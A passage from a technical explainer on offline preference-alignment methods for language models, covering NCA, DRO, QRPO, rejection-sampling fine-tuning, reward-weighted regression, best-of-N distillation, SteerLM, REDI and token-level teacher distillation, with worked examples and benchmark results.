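The first term pushes a response up and the second pushes it down. They balance at h_i = log(K q_i), which is above zero only if the response's softmax target is above 1/K. For the four responses, the balance points are 0.946, −0.054, −1.054 and −2.054, which are exactly the implicit rewards of the optimal policy. NCA pushes the responses in the same proportions as InfoNCA at the start of training, but later differs because each response stops at its own balance point.

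The highest-scoring of K responses always has a softmax target of at least 1/K, so its optimal implicit reward is between 0 and log K, which is 1.39 for four responses. With NCA on a labelled pair, the preferred response's optimal implicit reward is log 2, or 0.69, which is still positive. The rejected response's reward has no lower limit, so the gap between the two is unbounded.

The weak point is the estimate of Z(x), the average of exp(r/α) over the stored group. An error in this estimate shifts every target in the group in NCA, but only changes the group's weight in InfoNCA. The average estimates Z(x) only if the responses were sampled from the reference policy. If the four responses came from weak outside models, and the reference policy's own responses nearly all scored about 4, the correct target for A would be about 2 − 4 = −2. NCA would still raise A's probability, because A is the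 best of the four.

Absolute targets brought no clear advantage in general conversation. Trained on UltraFeedback, NCA scored 7.52 on MT-bench and 90.3% on AlpacaEval, slightly below InfoNCA on both. Human judges preferred NCA's answers to the one-pair DPO model's 59.4% of the time, a slightly higher rate than InfoNCA achieved against the same model.

The results for reasoning were different. Chen and colleagues trained two Mistral models on UltraInteract, a dataset of labelled pairs for mathematics, code and logic, and tested them on eight benchmarks. The table shows the average and some individual results for the larger model, Mixtral-8x7B.

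| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| LeetCode (code) | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| MATH | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| Average of all eight | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

NCA scored 7.8 points higher than DPO, mostly because DPO fell 6.2 points below the starting model. NCA improved on the starting model by only 1.6 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, NCA raised the average from 24.5 to 35.7, while DPO raised it to 25.5. Nearly three quarters of NCA's lead on that model came from the two sets of word problems. Both methods used labels without scores, so the results support fixing the absolute level but don't show whether scores help.

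Chen and colleagues think that reasoning suffers more because the preferred response is often the correct solution, and good alternatives are rare. A friendly reply may lose probability to another friendly reply, but most of the text that could gain probability from a correct proof is wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four other papers that found DPO harmful to mathematics or reasoning and gives a similar explanation.

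### DRO: learning Z(x) with a second network

A group of responses isn't always available. When a chatbot user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the developer gets one response with one rating. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, designed direct reward optimisation (DRO) for such data. The loss is the squared one above, with a learned function V(x) in place of β log Z(x):

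½ (r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))².

V is a second neural network that takes only the prompt and trains together with the policy on the same loss. Richemond and colleagues proved that only the optimal policy paired with V(x) = β log Z(x) gives zero loss, provided the data can include every response the reference policy can produce and no others. As with score gaps, the proof relies on the policy's probabilities summing to 1.

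In the four-response example, the policy initially equals the reference, and the best V is the average score, 0.5. B's score of 1 is above this, so its probability rises at first. As the probability of A grows, the best V rises towards 1.054, and B's target becomes slightly negative. V therefore has to change with the policy throughout training.

V resembles the baseline that online methods subtract from the reward, but an error in V does more harm. In online training, subtracting a constant from all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the average update, because the responses are sampled from the policy itself and its probabilities sum to 1. Stored responses come from a different distribution, so an error in V doesn't average out. If V is too low for a prompt, all the stored responses for that prompt get targets that are too high. Richemond and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting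 error in the policy. The bound shrinks as V approaches its best value and grows as β gets smaller.

The theorem needs data on every response, but DRO is meant for data with one response per prompt. With one response, setting V(x) = r(x, y) gives zero loss without changing the policy, so a value network that memorised every prompt's rating would give the policy no training signal. DRO depends on V generalising across prompts, so that it predicts roughly the rating a typical response would get.

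Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They compared it with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from responses individually marked as good or bad. With PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO's answers beat KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. Part of this lead may come from the extra information DRO received, since it was trained on the full scores and KTO only on whether each score was above the batch average.

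DRO worked much better when the policy and V had separate networks. In shorter runs with the smaller model, it beat the starting model 76.6% of the time with separate networks and 55.5% with a shared one. Using two networks takes more memory, though the value network doesn't generate text. The researchers describe their study as limited in tasks and scale, and it didn't include DPO. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) extends the approach to values at each step of a response, so training can also use scores for intermediate steps.

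### QRPO: choosing a reward for which Z(x) is known

Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), by Matrenok and colleagues, needs neither a second network nor an estimate of Z(x). It starts from the fact that Z(x) depends only on the distribution of scores. To see this, group all the responses to a prompt by their score. Responses with the same score r contribute the same factor exp(r/β), and their reference probabilities add up to P_ref(r|x), the probability that a reference sample has that score. The sum over all possible texts becomes a sum over scores:

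Z(x) = Σ_r P_ref(r|x) exp(r/β) = E[exp(r/β)],

where the expectation is over the scores of reference samples.

The error of an estimate from samples depends on the spread of the scores. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n samples has a standard error, relative to the true Z(x), of

√((exp(σ²/β²) − 1) / n).

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, exp(σ²/β²) is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. Even a relative error of 1 requires that many samples, a number Matrenok and colleagues give loosely as 10⁴⁰. The average depends mainly on scores about ten standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution produces a score that high about once in 10²³ draws.

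The ratio σ/β makes the estimate hard. With σ = β, 172 samples would give a relative error of 10%, but most training runs are meant to produce larger changes than that ratio allows.

QRPO therefore replaces the score with its quantile among reference samples, R_q(x, y). If scores are continuous, the quantiles of reference samples are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt, scorer or reference policy. For example, a reference sample has a quantile of at most 0.3 with probability 0.3, because those samples are the lowest-scoring 30%.

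With a uniform distribution, the expectation is a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

It is the same for every prompt. With β = 0.1, Z is 2,202.5 and β log Z is 0.77. The QRPO loss is

(R_q(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))².

A response should gain probability if its quantile is above β log Z and lose probability if it is below. The table gives the targets for β = 0.1.

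| Quantile | Target implicit reward | Optimal probability relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 3.7 times |
| 0.77 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.07 times |
| 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.006 times |

If the dataset pairs a response at quantile 0.95 with one at 0.9, QRPO raises the probability of both. DPO would lower the probability of the second relative to the first, even though the second scores higher than 90% of what the model writes.

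For small β, the largest possible increase is a factor of about 1/β. The optimal policy is close to best-of-N sampling with N = 1/β + 1, so β = 0.1 corresponds to choosing the best of 11 samples. Raw scores can require a far larger change at the same β.

A developer can give the rewards a different distribution by applying another function f to the quantile and replacing exp(t/β) in the integral with exp(f(t)/β). For example, the inverse of the normal distribution function makes the transformed rewards normally distributed, with Z = exp(1/(2β²)). Matrenok and colleagues proved that for small β, a broad class of increasing functions leads to nearly the same optimal policy once β is adjusted for each function's slope at t = 1. In preliminary tests, taking the logarithm of the quantile did slightly worse than using the quantile itself.

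The formula for Z fails when the reward has only a few possible values. Suppose code either passes or fails, and the reference policy's code passes 20% of the time. A failure then has a quantile of 0.8 and a pass has a quantile of 1. Using Z = 2,202.5 would multiply the probability of passing by 10, from 20% to an impossible 200%. The correct value is 0.8e⁸ + 0.2e¹⁰ = 6,790, which raises the probability of passing to 65%. For such rewards, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating how often each value occurs for each prompt and computing Z from those frequencies. They derived this version but didn't test it.

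### QRPO compared with DPO, SimPO and REBEL

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods (QRPO, REBEL, DPO and SimPO). For each method, 216 models were for conversation and nine were for writing code. The conversation models covered every combination of two starting models, two datasets, six ways of preparing the responses and nine pairs of learning rate and β. In the conversation tests, QRPO and REBEL used ArmoRM scores, while DPO and SimPO used labels based on those scores or, in some cases, UltraFeedback's original labels. The researchers selected each method's best model on validation prompts and reported its results on separate test prompts. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.

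| Starting model and dataset | Start | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO performed best with Llama and roughly tied with SimPO on Mistral, where ArmoRM also scored the leading methods almost equally. The search over configurations was unusually fair to each method, but each configuration was trained only once. The reported error margins come from repeatedly sampling the trained models, so they don't show how much results might differ with a second training run.

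For the coding task, the reward was the share of tests passed on LeetCode problems. The starting model passed 20.9% of tests. Training raised this to 22.3% with SimPO, 26.1% with REBEL, 30.2% with DPO and 32.7% with QRPO. QRPO's advantage over DPO is uncertain because the test set had only about 110 problems, and the two scored about the same on the validation problems (31.6% for QRPO and 31.7% for DPO). REBEL used the same pass rates as QRPO but did worse than DPO, so using the scores wasn't enough by itself to beat DPO.

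The researchers also tested for length bias, the tendency of trained models to favour long answers regardless of quality. They compared the length of each model's answers with the reference policy's answers to the same prompts, then checked whether longer answers had higher implicit rewards. Longer answers did have higher implicit rewards with DPO and SimPO, but not with QRPO and REBEL. SimPO divides log-probabilities by length, and its answers were shorter on average, but the longer ones still had higher implicit rewards. ArmoRM's developers had trained it to resist length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues suspect that turning its scores into labels loses this property. REBEL avoided the bias while matching score gaps rather than absolute targets, so the benefit seems to come from using scores.

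A model without this correlation can still write long answers. The best QRPO model trained from Llama on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons before the length correction and 49.8% after.

### Reference scores and where the responses come from

QRPO's extra computation comes before training, when the developer generates and scores n reference samples per prompt to estimate the quantiles. If a response's true quantile is 0.9, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of 0.095. With β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the target probability by a factor of 2.6.

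Whether more reference samples help depends on where the training responses come from. Matrenok and colleagues varied n for Llama with prompts from Magpie-Air. When the training responses were reference samples, results improved steadily with more reference scores. When the responses came from a stronger model, one to three scores were enough. Most of the stronger model's responses scored higher than nearly everything the reference policy wrote, so their quantiles were close to 1 however many samples the estimate used. Quantiles that close to 1 are also of little use for telling which of these responses is better, and the same would happen if the policy improved far beyond the reference.

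The best source of samples depended on β. At β = 0.1, reference samples gave better results than outside samples, even with fairly few reference scores. At β = 0.003, outside samples did better, and reference samples needed many scores to come close. The highest result overall came from outside samples with a small β.

With such a small β, however, QRPO no longer keeps the stored responses likely. A response should gain probability only if its quantile is above 0.95 at β = 0.01, or 0.99 at β = 0.001, which limits gains to the top 5% or 1% of reference samples. In one dataset of outside pairs, the better responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the worse ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, the better responses gained probability and the worse ones lost it, as intended, but at β = 0.01 and below, both lost probability.

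The best QRPO model from Llama on Magpie-Air used β = 0.0003 and a single reference score, so every quantile was either 0 or 1. A response that matched or beat the reference sample had a target log-ratio of +8, and one that scored lower had a target of −3,325. Training therefore almost entirely lowered the probability of the worse responses, and it stopped long before they reached their targets. The model improved because this happened to make better responses more likely. DPO depends on the same kind of generalisation, which makes it unpredictable. Matrenok and colleagues saw fast early gains in such runs, followed by sharp declines. They advise against such a small β for models that must do many tasks, and recommend a larger β with fresh samples between rounds.

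A larger project, Apertus, has since used QRPO to train open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It drew ten reference samples per prompt and also used them as training responses. According to *Apertus* (2025), QRPO and DPO performed similarly on the smaller model, and QRPO did better on the larger one. The project chose a length-normalised version of QRPO.

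## Imitating selected or weighted responses

The losses described so far nearly all compare the policy with a reference policy. Scores also have a simpler use, which is to decide which stored responses the policy should copy, and how strongly. Training is then ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a weight w(x, y) on each response:

−w(x, y) log π(y|x).

The reference policy does not appear in this loss, so the dataset needs only the text and the scores.

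### Keeping only the best responses

The simplest weights are 1 for responses worth copying and 0 for the rest, a method developers call rejection sampling. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) samples K responses to each prompt, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one, and repeats with new samples from the improved model. New samples are needed because a single fixed dataset would already have to include the responses that an optimal policy would give. Sampling, scoring and fine-tuning are separate steps, so only one model has to be in memory at a time, while PPO typically needs four. The selection uses only the order of the scores, so their offset and scale don't matter.

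In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) keep every response that scores above a threshold. A "Grow" step samples responses from the policy and adds them to the original training data. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the policy on this stored set, each with a higher threshold and a lower learning rate than the last. Scores were scaled to between 0 and 1, and the highest threshold was 0.99.

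On German-to-English translation, the supervised starting model scored 70.9 out of 100 on average. Training on all the sampled translations raised the average to 71.9, and four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, so most of that gain came from selection. A second Grow step, followed by three Improve steps, raised it to 83.1. The same scorer was used to select the training data and measure these results, which favours the method, but human raters also preferred ReST's translations to the supervised model's. Gulcehre and colleagues tried several more complex offline losses on the filtered data, but plain imitation did best.

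A threshold compares scores across prompts, so with a Bradley-Terry scorer it may keep every response to one prompt and none to another. Even when scores are comparable across prompts, hard prompts tend to drop out of the data.

Selection can also reward lucky guesses, since a model may guess the right answer and training on that response would teach it to guess. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which describes ReST as common in post-training, deals with this by selecting in two stages. The researchers first look for sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably earn good rewards. They then pick the best sample that follows such a sequence.

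### Weighting by the exponential of the score

Reward-weighted regression, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal introduced for robot control in 2007, keeps all the responses and gives each a weight of exp(r/β). Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, first subtract a baseline V, the average return that a learned network predicts for the situation. For a language model, the weight becomes

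exp((r(x, y) − V(x))/β).

Subtracting the baseline multiplies all of a prompt's weights by the same number, so it can greatly change how much that prompt counts relative to others, but not which of its responses the policy should favour. With β = 1 and no baseline, a prompt whose scores centre on 5 would count about 148 times as much as one whose scores centre on 0. Peng and colleagues found the baseline crucial in their experiments, which used simulated robots and characters rather than language.

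Small values of β make the weights extreme, so training mostly copies the top response. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because very large ones can make the gradients explode. The cap also gives the same weight to all responses that reach it, even if their scores differ.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) derives these weighting schemes from one procedure, expectation-maximisation. Suppose each response "succeeds" with a probability proportional to f(r), where f never decreases as the score r rises. To make success more likely, the procedure alternates between weighting samples from the current policy by f(r) and fitting the policy to the weighted samples. An exponential f gives reward-weighted regression, and an f that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold gives ReST.

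ReST-EM keeps only correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems. It restarts training from the original base model in every round, which hardly changes results on the training task but preserves more ability on other tasks. With PaLM 2 models, the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting to a small set of problems.

### Why the author of the responses matters

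Let μ(y|x) be the sampler, meaning the distribution that the stored responses come from. For one prompt, the average loss is

−Σ μ(y|x) w(x, y) log π(y|x).

Let W(x) = Σ μ(y|x) w(x, y), and define

p(y|x) = μ(y|x) w(x, y) / W(x).

This is a probability distribution as long as no weight is negative and at least one response that the sampler can write has a positive weight. The loss then equals

W(x) [KL(p ‖ π) + H(p)],

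where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of p. Neither W nor H depends on π, and the KL term is lowest when π = p. With unlimited data and capacity, weighted imitation therefore converges to the sampler's distribution times the weight, rescaled to sum to 1.

If the weights are exp(r/β) and the reference policy generated the responses, p is the optimal policy. If another model generated them, it replaces the reference policy in the formula. Peng and colleagues derive the same result by maximising improvement over the model that generated the responses while limiting the KL divergence from it.

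In weighted imitation, the sampler affects the learned policy even when the fit is perfect. A squared loss that fits the ratio π/π_ref is instead zero for the optimal policy on any sampler's responses, so the sampler affects the result only if some responses are missing or the policy can't fit them all.

Suppose a weak outside model wrote the four responses in the example, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The table uses β = 1.

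| Response | Sampler's probability | exp(score) | Product | Weighted imitation | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.427 | 0.644 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.718 | 0.544 | 0.314 | 0.237 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.147 | 0.085 | 0.032 |

The expected score is 1.08 instead of 1.49, and collecting more responses from the same model would not help. Selection has the same problem, since copying the best of four responses from this sampler would give A a probability of 0.344 and B 0.416, making the second-best response the most likely.

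Multiplying each weight by π_ref(y|x) / μ(y|x) restores the optimal policy. This factor is 2.5 for A and 0.625 for D. However, as with softmax targets, computing the factor requires the sampler's log-probabilities, and it can become extreme for long responses.

Imitation's dependence on the sampler can also be useful. Ratio-fitting losses set their targets relative to the reference policy, so the student may learn little from a stronger model's responses that the reference policy would almost never write. Imitation doesn't use the reference policy to set its targets, so with enough examples the student can learn to write as the stronger model does.

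### Distilling best-of-N sampling

Fine-tuning on the best of N reference samples imitates the best-of-N distribution, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an exact formula for it. Let F(y) be the probability that a reference sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N samples score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. If no two responses have the same score, the best sample is therefore y with probability

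π_N(y|x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

In the four-response example with a uniform reference and N = 4, A has a probability of 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.684. The other three have probabilities of 0.254, 0.059 and 0.004. This distribution is close to the optimal policy for β = 1, and its value under that objective is 1.03, against a maximum of 1.05.

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N.

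For N = 4 this bound is 0.64, and the divergence in the example is 0.59. The bound rises slowly, reaching 5.9 at N = 1,000. Many earlier papers used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it is accurate when every response is improbable, as with long text, but can be far too high when the best response is likely. With two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

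When the same text is very unlikely to come up twice, the distribution simplifies to

π_N(y|x) ≈ N π_ref(y|x) F(y)^(N−1).

Since F^(N−1) = exp((N − 1) log F), this is the formula for the optimal policy with log F(y) as the reward, β = 1/(N − 1) and Z = 1/N. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to interpret best-of-N as KL-regularised training on the logarithm of the quantile, whereas QRPO uses the quantile itself. In the example, responses do repeat, and the log-quantile reward alone would give probabilities of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. *BOND* adds a correction for repeats, which makes the match exact.

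The logarithm emphasizes avoiding bad responses more than finding excellent ones. Falling from a quantile of 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the logarithm by the same amount as falling from 1 to 0.5. For the original scores, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-N and the optimal policy become equivalent for long sequences if N grows exponentially with length.

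Supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N samples works offline, but it did poorly in two comparisons. It minimises KL(π_N ‖ π), the mean-seeking direction. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and could not get a good balance between reward and KL divergence with this method. Sessa and colleagues trained a T5 summariser with N = 8 and got lower reward quantiles by minimising KL(π_N ‖ π) than by minimising KL(π ‖ π_N).

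Both groups therefore use KL(π ‖ π_N), which is an average over the policy's own responses and so requires sampling throughout training. Amini and colleagues optimise it with PPO and call the method vBoN. Sessa and colleagues combine it with the opposite direction, KL(π_N ‖ π). Their practical algorithm trains the policy towards the best of two samples from a slowly updated copy of itself, because repeating best-of-2 M times amounts to best-of-2^M. Google used this algorithm for the Gemma 1.1 models.

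BoNBoN, by Lin Gui and colleagues, is an offline alternative. It adds the ordinary imitation loss on the best of N samples to an IPO-style loss on the best and the worst. The target gap comes from the best-of-N distribution itself. Under the approximation above, the log-ratios of the best and worst samples differ on average by

(N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)),

which is 5.5 for N = 4. (Amini and colleagues print the reciprocal, apparently by mistake.) In their film-review test, they counted which method produced the best available trade-offs between KL divergence and two measures of success. BoNBoN accounted for 4% and 7% of these, DPO for 42% and 10%, and vBoN for half in both cases.

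### Writing the score in the prompt

A model can also learn from every response if it takes the response's score as input. NVIDIA researchers introduced one such method, SteerLM, in 2023. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, developers first train a model to predict human ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, then use it to label a dataset with predicted ratings. They then use supervised fine-tuning to train the language model to generate each response from the prompt and the ratings. When they use the trained model, they specify the ratings they want.

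By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model produces the sampler's distribution among responses with the requested score:

π(y|x, g) ∝ μ(y|x) P(g|x, y),

where g is the score. In the four-response example, a request for a score of 2 always produces A. But if A and B had both received the top rating, the weak sampler from the earlier table would make B twice as likely as A, because it writes B twice as often. A request for a score of 3 has no training data behind it, and the result depends on how the model generalises.

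The model may also produce responses that don't match the ratings in its prompt. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that nothing in the original SteerLM explicitly enforces this match. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the trained model and adds a KL loss that moves it towards the distribution implied by the attribute predictor. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own modified version of SteerLM moved far from the starting model and had very high perplexity, meaning that its text was improbable. Researchers still use the idea as a baseline. *Steerable by Design* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 361,018 conversations with a list of attributes and levels before each question.

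Zhang and colleagues combine DPO with prompts that specify a target score. They turn a pair of responses with scores of 9 and 8 into two training pairs. The first response is preferred when the prompt specifies a score of 9, and the second is preferred when it specifies 8. Ordinary DPO would keep lowering the probability of the second response, although it is nearly as good. After training, they prompt the model for the highest possible score.

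They report gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard with several models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their further tests suggest that the gains don't come only from doubling the dataset. But the method doesn't use the size of the score gap directly. When the requested score is 9, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows without limit, whether the other response scored 8 or 1.

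### Which versions are offline

Several of these methods exist in both offline and iterative forms, depending on when the sampling happens.

| Method | When sampling happens | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K fine-tuning or ReST, one round | Before training | Offline |
| Reward- or advantage-weighted regression on a fixed dataset | Before training | Offline |
| SteerLM without its optional sampling stage | Before training | Offline |
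| Reward-augmented DPO on a fixed dataset | Before training | Offline |
| BoNBoN | Before training | Offline |
| RAFT, ReST and ReST-EM with several rounds, SteerLM 2.0 | Between rounds | Iterative |
| BOND, vBoN | Throughout training | Online |

Score filtering can also prepare data for online training. *ReST-RL* (2025) drops prompts on which the policy's scores barely vary or are all low, then trains with GRPO on the rest. It also uses partial solutions from high-scoring samples as starting points to help the policy find more good solutions to hard problems.

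### What low-scoring responses add

If no weight is negative, imitation never directly lowers a response's probability. A bad response becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to 1. This is enough when there are four possible responses. With long text, a correct solution can gain probability by drawing a little from each of countless other texts, with little effect on the mistakes the model tends to make.

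In the LeetCode experiment by Matrenok and colleagues, fine-tuning on correct solutions alone lowered the share of tests passed from 20.9% to 18.8%. DPO and QRPO, which also learned from worse solutions, raised it to over 30%. Both the drop and the gap between fine-tuning and the other two methods are larger than the error margins. The methods' loss functions also differ in other ways, so the use of low-scoring responses may not explain the whole gap.

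Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, tested the value of incorrect responses more directly, using reasoning traces (worked solutions) by DeepSeek-R1. Developers who distil such models usually discard the traces with wrong answers. Xu and colleagues' method, reinforcement distillation (REDI), keeps them for a second stage. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on 78,000 correct traces. The second uses 53,000 pairs of a correct trace y_w and an incorrect trace y_l for the same problem, and minimises

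−log π(y_w|x) / |y_w| + α log π(y_l|x) / |y_l|,

where |y| is the number of tokens and α is 0.8. This is imitation with a negative weight on mistakes.

The student was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table compares the student after five epochs of training on correct traces alone, the student after the second stage, and DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which was trained on 800,000 examples.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of five benchmarks |
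|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces only | 80.4% | 21.9% | 45.8% |
| REDI | 83.1% | 28.1% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.2% | 28.3% | 48.6% |

In May 2025, this was the best result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained offline on open data. The second stage also repeats correct traces, but accuracy from supervised training had levelled off by about the fifth epoch, so the repetition probably explains little of the gain. Xu and colleagues tuned their settings on MATH-500, which may have inflated their score on it, but the average rose by even more.

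On MATH-500, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 95.6% to 95.0%. The gain there came from solving the same kinds of problems more reliably. On AIME 2024, the share rose from 56.7% to 66.7%, but that is only three more problems.

Most of the benefit came from using incorrect traces at all, rather than from the unequal weights. After three epochs of supervised training, the starting model averaged 41.9%. DPO and SimPO both raised the average to 47.2%. REDI reached 47.7% with equal weights (α = 1) and 48.3% with α = 0.8.

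The unequal weights mainly make training more stable. With α = 1 and a high learning rate, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about 80.8% and then collapsed as both correct and incorrect traces became less likely. With α = 0.8 and the same learning rate, accuracy did not collapse, probably because correct and incorrect traces share much of their text. If the two traces are equally long, training raises the likelihood of an identical opening with weight 1 and lowers it with weight α, so α = 0.8 leaves a net increase. If the incorrect trace is less than 0.8 times as long as the correct one, dividing by length makes the shared opening less likely instead. Lowering α to 0.5 or 0.2 reduced peak accuracy, as training came closer to copying correct traces alone.

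The proof that weighted imitation converges to a definite distribution also fails if a weight is negative. The log-probability of an incorrect trace can fall without limit, so REDI's loss has no minimum for any positive α. The learning rate and the length of training therefore determine how far the policy moves. DPO's β offers some control over this movement, but the larger β gave lower peak accuracy in this experiment. With the best learning rate for each, DPO peaked at about 82.3% on MATH-500 with β = 0.001 and 81.2% with β = 0.01.

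## Scoring every token with a teacher model

REDI's loss doesn't distinguish the correct steps in an incorrect trace from the mistakes. Any loss that uses one score per response has this weakness, because it pushes the log-probability of every token in the same direction. If a solution goes wrong at token 400, a low score also lowers the probability of the 399 correct tokens before the mistake. Only an average over many responses can separate good tokens from bad ones, and this gets harder as responses get longer. In *SWE-OPD*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with coding agents whose histories can exceed 128,000 tokens.

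A larger, already aligned language model can act as the teacher instead and score each token.

### Splitting the implicit reward into tokens

Let s_t be the prompt plus the tokens before position t. The implicit reward of a response is then a sum over its tokens:

β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t β log(π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)).

Let V(s) be β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's possible completions of the text s. At the prompt, V is β log Z(x), and for a finished response it is the score. For the optimal policy, the term for token y_t equals V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), the change in value from adding the token. In reinforcement learning, this is called the token's advantage.

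Suppose each response in the four-response example has two tokens, and that A and B share their first token, as do C and D. With β = 1, the advantages are as follows.

| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.566 | 0.380 | 0.946 |
| B | 0.566 | −0.620 | −0.054 |
| C | −1.434 | 0.380 | −1.054 |
| D | −1.434 | −0.620 | −2.054 |

The totals are the implicit rewards described earlier. B starts well and ends badly, which its near-zero total doesn't show. A real teacher only approximates the optimal policy, so its log-ratios are estimates of these advantages.

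### ADPA: advantages from a preference-trained teacher

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, use these log-ratios in a method called ADPA. They fine-tune a teacher and a smaller student on the same example answers, then train the teacher further with DPO. The teacher from before DPO serves as its reference. The student writes one response ŷ to each prompt, and both versions of the teacher process it once. For each position, the researchers store the log-ratio of about 50 likely tokens, not only of the token that the student wrote. Training then minimises

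−log π(y_w|x) / |y_w| − γ Σ_t Σ_a π(a|s_t) log(π_DPO(a|s_t) / π_ref(a|s_t)),

where y_w is the dataset's preferred response, s_t comes from ŷ, and a runs over the stored tokens. The first part is ordinary imitation. The second rewards the student for giving more probability to tokens that DPO made more likely in the teacher.

Training on the second part alone would push the student to put all its probability on the token with the largest log-ratio. This part has no KL penalty, so only the imitation part and the limited training time restrain that effect. In one test, a reward model's scores for the student's answers fell once γ exceeded 3. The storage rule also drops tokens that were in the reference's top 50 but not in the DPO teacher's, and these can include the tokens that preference training suppressed most.

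The table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. ADPA+ first trains the student to match the DPO teacher's token probabilities on both preferred and rejected responses.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate against ADPA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.34 | 35.7% |
| DPO | 3.40 | 33.2% |
| Score-gap distillation (Fisch and colleagues' method) | 3.21 | 28.7% |
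| ADPA | 3.88 | 50.0% |
| ADPA+ | 4.02 | 53.8% |
| Teacher | 6.26 | 81.7% |

To test the value of finer scores, Gao and colleagues also trained students with PPO on the same teacher's log-ratios. A student that received the sum of the log-ratios as a single reward at the end won 27.7% of comparisons against ADPA, while one that received a separate reward for each token won 40.0%. ADPA's remaining advantage could come from scoring alternative tokens as well or from avoiding PPO.

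The reference teacher also matters, because without it the student learns only which tokens the DPO teacher gives high probability. Removing it lowered the win rate against full ADPA to between 31.6% and 46.2% for three students. Storing the teacher's responses instead of the student's similarly lowered the win rate, to 30.5%, and storing the dataset's preferred responses lowered it to 30.6%. The dataset's rejected responses did almost as well as the student's own, at 49.1%, perhaps because they are more like what a small model writes.

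### Value-based distillation and its guarantee

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, skip the student's responses and train on an existing set of DPO pairs. Their method, TVKD, adds a term to the reward for each token:

ψ_t = V_T(s_{t+1}) − V_T(s_t).

V_T is a value they compute from the DPO-trained teacher's logits, as β log Σ_a exp(logit_a / β).

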